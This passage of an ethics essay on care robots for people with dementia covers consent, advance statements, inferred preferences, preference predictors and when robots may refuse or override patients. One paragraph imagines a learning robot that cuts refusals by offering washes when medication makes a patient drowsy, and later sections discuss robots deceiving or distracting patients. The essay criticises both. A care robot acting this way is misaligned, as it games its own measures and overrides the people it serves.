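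The disagreement affects which reasons can justify a change to a care robot's behaviour. Under the Act, a carer may approve a new washing routine for a patient who can't decide, partly because it will prevent infections, with her wishes as one consideration among several. On the committee's reading, infections matter only as far as she would have cared about them. An English court would apply the Act, because Parliament has not made the convention part of domestic law. But carers can provide the kind of support the convention emphasises without settling the dispute. Deusdad mentions research in which a "buddy" or facilitator helps older people with cognitive problems to use and discuss new technology. A facilitator could sit with a patient while she tries out a change and help her say what she thinks of it.

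### Continuing consent, assent and dissent

Kubota and colleagues describe three routes to consent in dementia: asking the patient while she can decide, following wishes she recorded in advance, and asking someone else to decide for her. They cite a proposal to combine all three. For personalised robots they recommend "ongoing consent", in which the robot asks at several points, answers questions clearly and uses pictures, gestures or music to suit the stage of her dementia. The patient can withdraw at any time, in words or by showing distress. They also report that institutions and countries have no shared standard procedure, and that it is unclear even who should give consent.

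A patient who can't give legally valid consent may still assent or dissent, and recent English cases show that both need careful interpretation. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that people who lack legal capacity to decide where they live can still give valid consent to confinement. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), a person needs a basic awareness of the arrangements, enough to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent. The ruling covers only confinement, so a care home can't rely on it to treat a patient's smile as consent to being filmed.

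Judges have already distinguished consent from contentment. Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* reports on a 16-year-old with autism and a severe learning disability who trusted his carers and thought of his placement as home. The judge did not need to decide whether he had consented, but would have found that he had not, because the evidence didn't show that he understood the restrictions. Similarly, a patient who strokes a robot and calls it by name shows that she is fond of it, but this doesn't establish whether she accepts its camera.

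A patient's objection can carry more legal weight in research than in ordinary care. Under the Act, researchers who want to include someone without capacity must consult a person who cares about her, and must leave her out if that person advises she would have refused. During the study they may do nothing to which she appears to object, even if she shows it only by resisting, unless they are protecting her from harm or relieving pain or discomfort. In ordinary care, the carer has to weigh her objection. A woman who could stop a robot's trial by pushing it away may therefore lose that veto when her care home buys the same robot.

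Consent is difficult here because an adaptive robot keeps experimenting after the trial ends. Tamir quotes World Health Organization guidance against using AI to experiment on people in health care without valid informed consent. Care homes could voluntarily follow the research rule and end any experiment by the robot as soon as the patient appears to object.

Researchers know little about how consent to robots holds up over time. Deusdad notes that research projects need ethics committee approval, but that nobody has followed up on their ethical consequences after they ended. The Barcelona feeding study avoided the difficulty by excluding people with dementia. Researchers could usefully ask patients after one month, and again after six, what they thought they had agreed to.

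### Advance statements

A patient who expects to lose capacity can write down what she wants from a robot. She may welcome one that plays music and reminds her to drink, but refuse to let any robot wash her or speak in her daughter's voice. Kubota and colleagues mention that a growing number of older people are starting to use assistive technology early, in case their memory later fails. Someone who has lived with a robot for a year can write a much better statement than someone who has only read about one.

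Such a statement has limited legal force. The Act makes advance refusals binding when they concern specified treatment by someone providing health care. A refusal of a companion robot probably falls outside that, as does an agreement to accept any kind of robot, though both would count as written wishes in a best-interests decision. Even a refusal of treatment doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to think that something the patient didn't anticipate has happened and would have changed her mind. Robots are improving quickly, so a relative could easily make that argument about a refusal written five years earlier. The patient can make the argument harder by giving her reasons. If she refuses to be washed by a machine because she wants a person there, and not just because the machine might hurt her, the arrival of gentler machines doesn't weaken her refusal.

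### When the robot has to notice the refusal

If no carer is in the room and the patient can't use a switch, the robot has to detect her distress and treat it as a refusal. Her consent then depends on its sensors. Their errors are more common with dementia, and are a large part of the reason she needs to be able to refuse. If the software mistakes her grimace for a smile, that one error will make it both record that she likes the flannel and miss her objection to it.

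Learning can make this problem worse. Suppose a robot loses points whenever a patient refuses a wash. It may learn that she refuses less often when her medicine makes her drowsy, and start offering washes just after she takes it. The robot never overrides a refusal and its log records her consenting more often, but she is agreeing when she may be less able to decide.

Designers should keep refusal out of the robot's learning system as far as possible. The robot should count refusals but not adapt its behaviour to reduce them. It should treat silence as a refusal of anything more intrusive than a reminder. Someone who knows the patient also needs to watch a whole session from time to time.

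It also helps to ask people from outside the patient's daily routine. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) discusses TW, a care-home resident who repeatedly objected to living there, mainly to people from outside the home rather than to the staff she saw every day. An experienced assessor who had been unable to meet her concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. The council then took a neutral position, partly because the assessor might not have understood the full facts. A robot at TW's bedside could have recorded months of calm co-operation even though she objected to living there.

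Kubota and colleagues suggest that a robot's long record of a patient's choices could help clinicians assess her competence. The record might help her by showing that she decides well in the mornings. But she could also lose the right to refuse the robot because of evidence from its own sensors. A patient should have to agree separately to having the record used in this way, and a clinician should still assess her in person.

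### Which changes need which consent

A sensible consent process would focus most on changes that the patient is unlikely to notice or can't easily undo.

| Change | If she can decide | If she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Speed within agreed limits | No new request, but the robot tells her and she can reverse it | The same, and a carer watches how she reacts |
| New kind of touch | A clear yes beforehand, then a trial she can stop | A best-interests decision, and her assent each time |
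| New source of data | A separate yes for each source, which stays off until then | A best-interests decision after consulting people who know her |
| Reports to family or staff | A yes that covers who reads them, what they contain and why | A decision by someone other than the reader, where possible |
| New way of persuading her | A yes to a person, after hearing an example | A best-interests decision, and the robot stops if she resists |

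In the opening example, the faster spoon would not require a new request for consent if it stayed within the limits the woman accepted in March. She will notice the change at the next mouthful and can complain. She may never notice that the camera is analysing her face, so that needs separate consent. The weekly summary does too, because she can't take back what her daughter has already read. If the woman lacked capacity and her daughter held a power of attorney, the daughter would be deciding whether to send herself the reports, which is why the table lists someone else as the preferred decision-maker.

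A limit also has to stay where the patient set it. If the robot's top speed rose by 5% a month, each increase would be hard to notice, but the speed would double in a little over 14 months. Carers should therefore compare the robot's behaviour with what the patient originally agreed to, not with how it behaved last month.

The last row of the table covers changes such as a new tone of voice, which affect the patient's answers to every other request. Kubota and colleagues would have the robot itself ask for consent. That is convenient for small matters, but if the robot has learnt which tone gets a yes from the patient, a person should ask her whether the robot may use it.

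### How often to ask

The case for asking the patient before each change is that she consented to the robot as it was, and many small changes can add up to one she would have refused. Each request also shows her what the robot has inferred about her, so she can correct it.

A robot that makes three small adjustments a day and asks the patient to approve each one would make about 90 requests a month. FEAST's home users soon tired of its confirmation pages. For someone with dementia, each question may also be a reminder of something she can't remember. If she says yes because she is tired, her answer would still look like careful consent in the robot's log.

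English law offers a warning, on a larger scale, about requiring too many checks. In 2014, the Supreme Court's Cheshire West ruling adopted a broad test that brought many contented people within the formal safeguards against deprivation of liberty. Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) reports that applications in England rose from 13,715 to 137,540 in a year and to around 300,000 by 2022–23, with a backlog of over 120,000. Assessors spent as much time on people living contentedly at home as on people who were resisting. The Supreme Court abolished that test in 2026, and the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* reports that disability rights charities reacted with alarm. Fewer checks leave more time for each one, but some people who need a check will not get it.

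For a robot, the better compromise is probably to ask the patient at once about the changes in the last four rows of the table and to discuss the small ones together in a monthly talk with a carer. The talk should take place at the patient's best time of day, with the robot there to show what has changed. If a change seems to upset her before then, the carer should hold the talk sooner.

### People who never agreed to the robot

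A camera aimed at one patient's face also films the person in the next bed, and a microphone picks up sound through a curtain. The patient can't consent for her roommate, and neither can a relative who holds the patient's lasting power of attorney, because under the Act that power covers only the welfare and property of the person who granted it. If the roommate also lacks capacity, someone has to make a separate decision in her best interests, and it is hard to see how being recorded by another patient's robot would serve those interests.

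Visitors can leave, but if friends stay away because of the microphone, that is a serious loss for the patient. A visible light and a button that pauses recording would help. Staff have less choice, since an aide who objects to the robot may have to leave her job. Her manager could also use the robot's logs to see how fast she works. Tamir would forbid any secondary use of the data without the consent of the patient or whoever decides for her. That protects the patient but gives the aide no say over recordings of herself.

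Other people's reactions can also mislead the robot. If a visitor says "too fast" about a television programme, the robot may slow the spoon. It is better to choose sensors that pick up less. A microphone against the patient's throat, like the one Padmanabha and colleagues used, should capture far less of a neighbour's conversation than one on the robot. The robot could instead discard every voice except the patient's, but to recognise the roommate's voice reliably it might have to store a sample of it, which would be another recording the roommate never agreed to.

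## When may a robot act on a preference it has only inferred?

A patient is dozing in her chair after lunch, and her tea is just out of reach. On most afternoons she wakes thirsty and asks for it. The robot could move the cup now, wait until she asks, or wake her to find out. She has said nothing about the tea today, so the robot would be acting on a guess if it moved the cup.

The argument for moving the cup has three premises:

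1. Respecting a patient means doing what she wants.
2. The robot can often estimate what she wants.
3. Asking her has a cost.

If all three are true, the robot should sometimes act unasked. Good human carers already do, because asking permission to straighten every blanket would soon annoy the patient. But the argument would equally support washing a patient who hasn't asked to be washed.

### Asking or acting

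A simple rule for telling such cases apart is that the robot should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Here p is the chance that the robot's inference is right, L is the harm if it is wrong, and c is the burden the question places on the patient. The left side is the expected harm from acting on the guess. The table assumes that p is 0.9 and c is 1.

| Act | L | Expected harm | Result | Certainty needed to act unasked |
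|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving her cup | 5 | 0.5 | Act | 80% |
| Turning off her television | 20 | 2 | Ask | 95% |
| Starting to wash her | 100 | 10 | Ask | 99% |

The last column comes from rearranging the rule, which gives 1 − c/L.

The values of L are invented, and someone would have to choose them for a real robot. Choosing them badly can do as much damage as guessing wrongly what the patient wants. A blind patient who remembers where she put her cup may be scalded if the robot moves it, so for her L might be 50, and the robot should ask first.

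The robot's confidence also has to match how often it is right. If it reports 90% certainty but is right only 70% of the time, the expected harm of moving the cup is 1.5, and it should have asked. An overconfident robot asks too rarely, so it misses the answers that would show it was overconfident.

Applying the rule to each act separately can go wrong even when every number is right. Moving the cup has an expected harm of 0.5 each time, which is less than the burden of 1 for asking, so the robot never asks. But if this patient wants her cup left alone, the robot will make the same mistake every afternoon. Over 300 afternoons the expected harm is 0.1 × 5 × 300 = 150, which one question could have prevented. By the third afternoon, the total expected harm already exceeds the burden of asking. The robot should therefore weigh a question against all the future acts that depend on the answer.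 This matters most for patients who don't complain, because the others will correct the robot themselves.

The rule also leaves out the option of doing nothing. Suppose there is no point in asking because the patient can't give a usable answer. If a wanted wash is worth 10 to her and an unwanted one is worth −100, then washing her when the robot is 90% sure she wants it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so the robot should leave her alone and call a carer.

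The burden of asking, c, should measure how a question affects the patient, not how much of the robot's time it takes. If a care home counted the robot's time, every question would look like a burden, but for some patients c is negative. A woman who has few decisions left may like being asked whether she wants tea or coffee, even though she has said tea every day for a year, so the robot should ask her however certain it is. Another patient may find the fortieth question of the day much harder to bear than the first, in which case c rises with every question.

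### How well relatives and machines predict

The best evidence on guessing what patients want comes from medicine, where doctors often have to treat people who can't say what they want. In many countries, whoever decides for such a patient is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into the factual question of what the patient would have chosen and the moral claim that others ought to make the same choice.

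Even people who love a patient find it hard to predict what she would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their earlier review of 16 studies, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). In those studies, patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates, usually relatives, tried to predict the answers. Across 19,526 predictions, the surrogates were correct about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than the legal next of kin.

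The evidence is mixed on whether discussing the patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. The review found that it didn't help, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had done so were considerably more accurate. Across the studies that paper compares, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule based on what most Americans want, which uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%, so on these questions, at least, knowing the patient gave relatives no advantage over the rule. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios in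 this comparison were easier.

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, their patient preference predictor would use large surveys that link people's treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that this treats a patient as a typical member of a group. As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states the objection, medical decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or social class.

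*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds to that objection by proposing the P4, a language model further trained on one person's emails, health records and past treatment decisions. The P4 would predict which treatment the person would want, how much they would want their family involved, and how sure they would be about both.

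The full P4 doesn't exist yet. Its proposers were still working on a prototype in April 2026, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. In the closest test so far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. They trained one model on demographic data, one on the kind of data found in health records, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped more accurately than the participants' partners did. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%.

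That accuracy is useful to a doctor who has nothing better, but about three in ten predictions are still wrong, on a single yes-or-no question. A care robot with the same accuracy would have to ask even about the cup, because 0.294 × 5 is 1.47.

Earp and colleagues find more encouragement in a study in which a language model imitated 1,052 people after a two-hour interview with each. The model matched their answers to a social survey about 85% as often as they matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, for example, the model matches about 68% of them. The 85% is a relative rate, so it can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%, which is simple agreement.

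### Prediction is not permission

Suppose a robot becomes 99.5% accurate at guessing when a patient wants to be washed. The expected harm of acting on its guess is 0.5, which is less than the burden of asking, so the rule would let it start undressing her without asking. Most people would think this wrong even if she did want a wash. By asking, the robot gets her permission as well as information, and no prediction can supply permission, however accurate. Similarly, a neighbour who takes a woman's car because he correctly guesses she would lend it has still taken it without her permission.

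One way to repair the rule is to add a term, W, for the wrong of acting without permission, which the robot commits whether or not it guesses correctly. The robot then asks the patient first whenever (1 − p) × L + W exceeds c. For the cup, W is close to zero. If W is 20 for a wash, the robot asks even when it is certain of its guess. But this still weighs permission against other considerations, so a patient who found questions burdensome enough would lose her protection. It is safer to require permission first, and to use the rule only for acts the patient has already allowed in general terms.

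Annoni (2024) makes a similar objection about medicine in *It is not about autonomy*, arguing that respecting a patient's autonomy isn't the same as giving her the "right" treatment. If acting on her presumed values were enough, a doctor could respect a competent patient's autonomy while secretly giving her a placebo, as long as the doctor reasonably assumed she would prefer it.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that a competent patient's current choice comes first, and that deceiving her undermines it even if the deception fits her values. If she can't choose, others should look first to her advance directive and then to the values she held when she could choose. Following those values, even when others have only inferred them, respects her more than relying solely on other people's view of what is good for her.

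This is a good answer for an unconscious patient. It does little to justify a robot acting unasked, because most of its patients are awake, and many people with dementia can still say whether they want tea. Earp and colleagues' own argument implies that someone who can choose should usually get to choose. Annoni believes preference predictors can still be justified on other grounds. Annoni's own summary, *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), mentions honouring the patient's identity and easing the burden on those who decide for her. The equivalent for a care robot would be sparing the patient tiresome questions, which is worth doing if she agrees they are tiresome.

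A patient can give a robot standing permission instead of approving each act. If she tells it to move things on her table as it sees fit but never to touch her papers, it has permission to move her cup even when it guesses wrong about what she wants. Standing permission works less well for washing and other intimate care, because a patient who has agreed in principle may not want it at that moment.

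A robot's guesses about a patient's preferences can help her decide what to permit. Earp and colleagues (2026) discuss a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for a person to correct while she still can. The patient's monthly talk with a carer about the robot's small changes could work the same way. The robot could read out the preferences it has inferred, such as having the curtains open by eight, and act only on those she confirms.

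### From rare treatments to daily acts

Predictions of what a patient wants are easier to check in daily care than in decisions about treatment. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask the patient whether the doctors guessed correctly, and if the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want. A robot that pours tea for a patient can see within minutes whether they drink it, though they may do so only because it is there.

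The number of decisions is the biggest difference. A robot that performs 200 small acts a day and is right 90% of the time makes 20 mistakes a day. Each may be trivial, but together they are like living with someone who doesn't listen, and adding up the values of L leaves that harm out. Protesting also takes effort, and when a patient has given up complaining about the curtains, the robot gets no sign that it is wrong and its confidence in the wrong inference may rise.

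The main safeguard in the medical proposals doesn't carry over to care robots. Earp and colleagues want doctors and relatives to remain responsible for every decision and to treat the P4's prediction as one piece of evidence. Critics worry that a family under stress will find it hard to reject a computer's answer. With a care robot, there may be nobody to check the inference, because people won't discuss a decision as small as opening the curtains, and the carer may see only that they are open. The robot should therefore act unasked only in ways that the patient can notice and easily reverse.

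Relatives may also want a say in how the predictions are used. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. A daughter who feels this way may tell the robot to stop putting sugar in her mother's tea. This would replace her mother's preference with her own, so the robot shouldn't record the change as something it has learnt about her mother.

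The demand for reasons does apply to care robots. Earp and colleagues imagine a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) that supports its prediction with an old email, in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. His family could then judge how much weight the email deserves. A robot can tell a patient that it opened the curtains because she asked for this on the last six mornings. That gives her a specific reason to dispute, which a confidence score would not.

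Earp and colleagues say that the P4 should predict the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, which isn't always the one she would choose. They don't want doctors to withhold an intravenous drug just because a fear of needles would have made her refuse it. The same approach would be dangerous in daily care, because a robot could infer that a woman who values her health "really" wants to go for a walk, when she would say no if it asked. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) points out that preference predictors also raise the question of overruling competent patients. A robot that has failed to ask a patient what she wants shouldn't be able to overrule her by claiming to predict her wishes.

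### Relational autonomy

Theories of relational autonomy, like the one behind the Barcelona feeding study, hold that people form and carry out their wishes with the help of others, so a person who depends on others can still be autonomous. The discussion so far has covered only wishes that a patient states or a machine guesses.

Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, applies the idea of relational autonomy to people in the early stages of dementia. The people around a patient can help to identify her wishes, act on them, and take responsibility by giving reasons for what they did. Kropf believes that robots can help with the first two tasks. In one example, a small humanoid robot called NAO recognises that a woman needs the toilet and either alerts a nurse or accompanies her. It can't support her if she stumbles, but it will answer the same question however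 often she asks. Kropf doubts that a robot can fully justify a decision, since any reason it gives comes from its program, but thinks that even the appearance of a justification may be useful.

The approach is useful in practice when a robot has to guess what a patient wants. If a patient has become hard to understand, her sister may know that she hums when she is bored and goes quiet when she is in pain. The robot could ask the sister before consulting a database.

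The most serious objection is that relational autonomy can make other people's decisions look like the patient's own. Kropf argues that when a robot intervenes to keep someone from falling out of a chair, it can even strengthen her relational autonomy. The intervention may well be justified, but if she was trying to stand up, it kept her safe by frustrating her wish, and calling the result autonomy hides that loss. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a robot keeps a patient from leaving a building. Li sees this as a conflict within autonomy, because the robot can support someone who can't make safe decisions while also jeopardising her freedom to decide. Li's description is better because it acknowledges what the patient can lose.

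The same caution applies to relatives. The sister's knowledge is evidence about the patient, and the 68% figure shows how often such evidence misleads. A robot rewarded for keeping a patient engaged has an incentive to infer that she wants company, which weakens Kropf's argument that a robot may be more objective than a relative because it has no goals of its own.

### The robot as a moral avatar

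Some preferences are about which of two good things matters more when they conflict. A woman who has been sitting still for an hour may be resting or ill. Whether the robot should disturb her depends partly on how she weighs her peace against her health, which it can't infer from a record of her favourite drinks.

Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, proposes that a care robot should act as its user's "moral avatar", an extension of her moral character. Researchers would first interview people who need care about which values matter to them, such as health, privacy and independence. The robot would then ask its user about situations in which these values conflict. For example, it might ask how often to check on her if she isn't moving, or whether to send her medical data to a hospital. It would infer from her answers how she ranks the values, apply the ranking to new situations,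 and revise it as she corrects its decisions. She could overrule the robot at any time.

The avatar would help to set L and c in the ask-or-act rule. L would be high for sending data without asking if the patient prizes privacy, and for missing a warning if she is anxious about her heart. The robot gets these values by asking her. Misselhorn prefers this to inferring them from her behaviour, which could violate her privacy before the robot knew how much she cares about it. The training is laborious, but it lets the patient grant standing permission, which a hidden prediction lacks.

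Misselhorn considers the objection that people who delegate moral decisions to a machine give up part of their autonomy. She answers that the avatar decides only when the user can't, for example when the user is about to forget her medicine. A remote-controlled robot would leave every decision to the user, but it couldn't remind her of something she had forgotten.

A harder problem is that a ranking of values doesn't determine what someone wants. Two women may both put independence above health. One wants no reminders about her tablets because they feel like nagging. The other wants every reminder because a missed tablet could put her in hospital, where she would lose her independence. An avatar based only on their rankings would treat them alike and be wrong about one of them. To get both right, it would have to ask each woman about her tablets, although it was meant to make such questions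 unnecessary.

The avatar is also unavailable to the patients whose wishes are hardest to discover. Misselhorn intends it only for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired, because they have to train and correct it. If such a person later developed dementia, the avatar would still be using the values she gave it, and she would gradually lose the ability to revise them. A human representative could notice that she had changed, and would have to answer for ignoring the change. Misselhorn accepts that such a machine can't bear responsibility.

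### Past values and present enjoyment

A woman who was a vegetarian for fifty years because she thought it wrong to kill animals might develop advanced dementia, forget her reasons, and reach happily for the ham on her neighbour's plate. A feeding robot would infer from her old letters that she doesn't want ham, and from her face that she does. The ask-or-act rule can't settle this, because applying it requires knowing the chance that the inference is right, and people disagree about what would make it right.

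The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) gives the best-known defence of putting a patient's past wishes before her present ones. It distinguishes experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, in living the kind of life one thinks good. Someone with advanced dementia can still enjoy things, but Dworkin believed that she can no longer judge what makes her life good, so her earlier judgement keeps its authority. He accepted that if a patient had once refused life-saving treatment in the event of dementia, doctors should let her die even if she now seemed content.

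The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser answered Dworkin in a 1995 article, *Dworkin on Dementia*. She argued that people who write instructions for a future with dementia know little about what it will be like, and that many of them don't think of their lives as a story that needs a fitting end. In her view, the patient's present interests should come first, because the patient the carers see now is the one who will suffer or benefit. Misselhorn's work lends some support to Dresser's first point, since she observes that people weigh values differently at different ages and find the change hard to anticipate.

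The two views differ less over a robot's daily work than over life-and-death decisions. In daily matters such as music, the temperature of the bath and when to open the curtains, the robot should normally go by what the patient enjoys now. If a man who used to despise sentimental songs now beams when he hears them, the robot can play them. Dworkin could agree, because such tastes are usually experiential interests.

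The ham is different because she gave up meat out of conviction. Earp and colleagues design the P4 to find the values a patient held when she was last autonomous, so it would favour the letters. But they also say doctors should ask about her current attitudes, both as clues to her earlier values and because they may matter in themselves. Dresser's view has a further weakness when a robot is involved, because the robot may have produced the enjoyment it detects, as with the man who came to like its evening quizzes.

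The robot should not offer her ham until the people who know her have discussed it. It shouldn't settle the question itself by comparing the strength of two signals. Those people should also watch how she behaves when no one is offering her ham, and they might ask the kitchen for a vegetarian version. If she likes that, she can enjoy it without anyone having to decide whether her vegetarian principles still apply.

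## May a care robot refuse or override the patient?

A patient who says "fetch me a whisky" or "leave me alone" has stated a preference, unlike the vegetarian reaching for ham, who hasn't said what she wants to eat. The patient's family or the robot's maker may still have set the robot to do something else. The robot overrides her if it acts against her stated preference or refuses to carry it out.

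*Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) gives the example of an older person who climbs onto a chair to get something from a cupboard. A robot in the room could remind the person of a fall last month, try to talk them down or distract them by offering tea, refuse to steady the chair, message their daughter, or take hold of them. These responses run roughly from least to most severe, but someone who fears that their daughter will move them into a care home may mind the message more than being held.

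Any of the five can be paternalistic. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* (Liedo, 2024) uses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good. (This is not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote *Life's Dominion*.) A robot that keeps the man off the chair to save his daughter a trip to the hospital isn't being paternalistic and needs some other justification. Paternalism is soft if his choice isn't informed or voluntary, for example because he doesn't know that the chair has a cracked leg. It is hard if he knows the risk and accepts it.

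### The five acts

A first reminder is nearly always harmless. If the man has forgotten that the chair wobbles, the reminder gives him information he was missing when he chose, which is soft paternalism at most. By the tenth reminder he knows, and the robot is pressuring him. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, suggest letting users turn such prompts off, and perhaps on again later. They have in mind someone who would rather be bruised for a week than stay seated or use a walker.

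Persuasion leaves the decision with the patient as long as it works by giving him reasons, whereas distraction makes him lose track of what he wanted. Carers of people with dementia routinely distract them, often kindly, but distracting someone who can decide for himself is hard paternalism, and he may never notice it.

A robot's refusal to help is a mild restriction on a patient who can get up and help himself. But a patient who can't walk gets no drink if the robot won't fetch one, so for her a refusal has the same effect as physical prevention. Refusing to bring a second dose of painkillers to a man who has forgotten the first is soft paternalism and easy to defend, but it is hard to defend refusing to bring cigarettes to a man who knows what they do to him.

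A robot that reports on a patient does not stop the patient from doing anything at the time, but the people it informs may intervene. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, give monitoring by the robot as an example of what can cause tension between older people and their carers. It is soft paternalism for the robot to tell a nurse that a patient seems unusually confused, and hard paternalism to tell her that a clear-headed patient has started drinking again. Sorell and Draper think the robot should normally report nothing without permission, though they accept that it may sometimes have to report a fall against the patient's wishes.

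Physically stopping someone can be soft paternalism if it is brief. The robot might hold the man back just long enough to tell him about the chair's cracked leg, then let go. Holding him after that is hard paternalism, and either hold may count as restraint in English law. An arm strong enough to hold an adult on a chair can also pull him off it.

Soft paternalism is much easier to justify than hard, so carers and makers will be tempted to call every override soft. But an override is soft only if the patient is uninformed or confused, and a robot is badly placed to establish that. Sorell and Draper discuss a person who orders a lifting robot to drop him from a balcony. They would have the robot refuse even if his decision might be competent, because it can't normally tell whether it is. This reasoning is sound when obeying would kill the person, but it doesn't justify refusing him a biscuit,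 because the same uncertainty would then let the robot refuse any request.

### More than ten popsicles a day

Kubota and colleagues retell a case that a carer described in an earlier study. A woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer was feeling ill and wanted to eat only popsicles, more than ten a day. The popsicles gave her joy but upset her stomach and her blood sugar. Carers in the study suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and turn down her requests so that the carer didn't have to.

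Saying no to someone ten times a day is exhausting, and a carer who leaves this to a robot may have more patience for everything else. But the robot would only be announcing the carer's decision. If the patient thinks the robot decided, she doesn't know whom to plead with. The carer also stops seeing how she takes the refusal, which might have shown that the rule was too strict.

If she can't connect the popsicles with her stomach ache, refusing them is soft paternalism. But she may understand the connection and think the popsicles are worth it. If the cancer has left her little time, she also has less reason than most people with diabetes to give up a pleasure now to protect her health in ten years. The craving may itself be a symptom, because ice soothes a sore mouth and is easy to eat when a patient feels sick. A robot that stopped the requests would hide that symptom from the people who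 could treat it.

Kubota and colleagues consider two gentler responses. The robot could explain why it can't give her a popsicle right now, or it could change the subject. A personalised robot might be especially good at changing the subject because it knows what else she likes, but they acknowledge that distracting her protects her health by restricting her autonomy. The explanation is also a problem, because "I can't" is untrue if the robot is able to open the freezer. The robot could truthfully say "Your carer asked me not to", and she would then know whom to complain to.

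Kubota and colleagues say people will probably expect a robot to put health and safety before autonomy, as they expect of human carers. That prediction doesn't justify the practice. The researchers also point out that people with dementia who can't carry out their decisions can often still express what they want, and this woman clearly can. Her carer could agree a daily number of popsicles with a dietitian, try sugar-free ones, and have the robot hand those over without comment. When she asks for more, the robot would call the carer, who can say no or give in. The carer would still have to refuse her sometimes, but less often.

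### Whose robot is it?

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses to a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank. The poll described two fictional patients. Emma, who is 68 and an alcoholic, is too frail to fetch things, and her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. Emma orders her robot to bring her a drink, and Jack orders his to bring him junk food.

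In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said the robot should always obey a patient who owned it also said it should never obey a patient who didn't. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

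The article doesn't say how the initiative found its respondents, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion. The shift between the two versions of the question is more informative, because the same people answered both.

A rule based on who owns the robot is hard to defend, though. Alcohol harms Emma equally whoever paid for the robot. A hospital might reasonably decline to lend out a robot that serves drinks if Emma could easily get a drink some other way. She can't, so the hospital would be deciding what she drinks in her own home because it had bought the robot. The rule would also give the most freedom to patients who can afford their own.

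Refusing isn't necessarily safe either. A person dependent on alcohol can have seizures if she stops drinking suddenly, so a robot that refused every drink from Monday onwards could put Emma in hospital.

Addiction also blurs the line between soft and hard paternalism, because Emma may want to stop drinking but be unable to. One respondent proposed that the robot refuse once or twice, with some "caring rhetoric", and then obey, but Emma would soon learn to repeat the request until it did. Another respondent's proposal, that patient and doctor go through the programming together, is more promising. If Emma tells the robot in the morning to refuse her in the evening, its refusal will follow one of her stated wishes while going against the other. To make this work, the robot could let her cancel the instruction at any time but apply the change only the next morning.

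### A rule learnt from examples

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson describe how they tried to have a computer learn when a robot should challenge a patient's refusal. Their humanoid robot, Nao, finds a patient who is due to take a medicine, brings it to her and reminds her to take it. If necessary, it e-mails an overseer, typically a doctor.

The robot has three duties: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each is a prima facie duty, which holds unless another outweighs it. The Andersons gave a learning program cases in which people had judged a particular decision ethically correct. From these, the program extracted the rule that the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect her welfare.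 All this learning happens during design, so the rule doesn't adapt to the patient.

For each medicine, the overseer enters when the patient should take it, the greatest harm that could come from missing it, how long that harm takes to develop, the greatest benefit of taking it and how long the patient takes to lose that benefit. As the hours pass, the robot recalculates how far it is satisfying or violating each duty. It reminds the patient once the rule ranks reminding above waiting. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The robot might therefore e-mail the overseer the same day about a missed blood thinner, but it should not do so for a missed vitamin pill.

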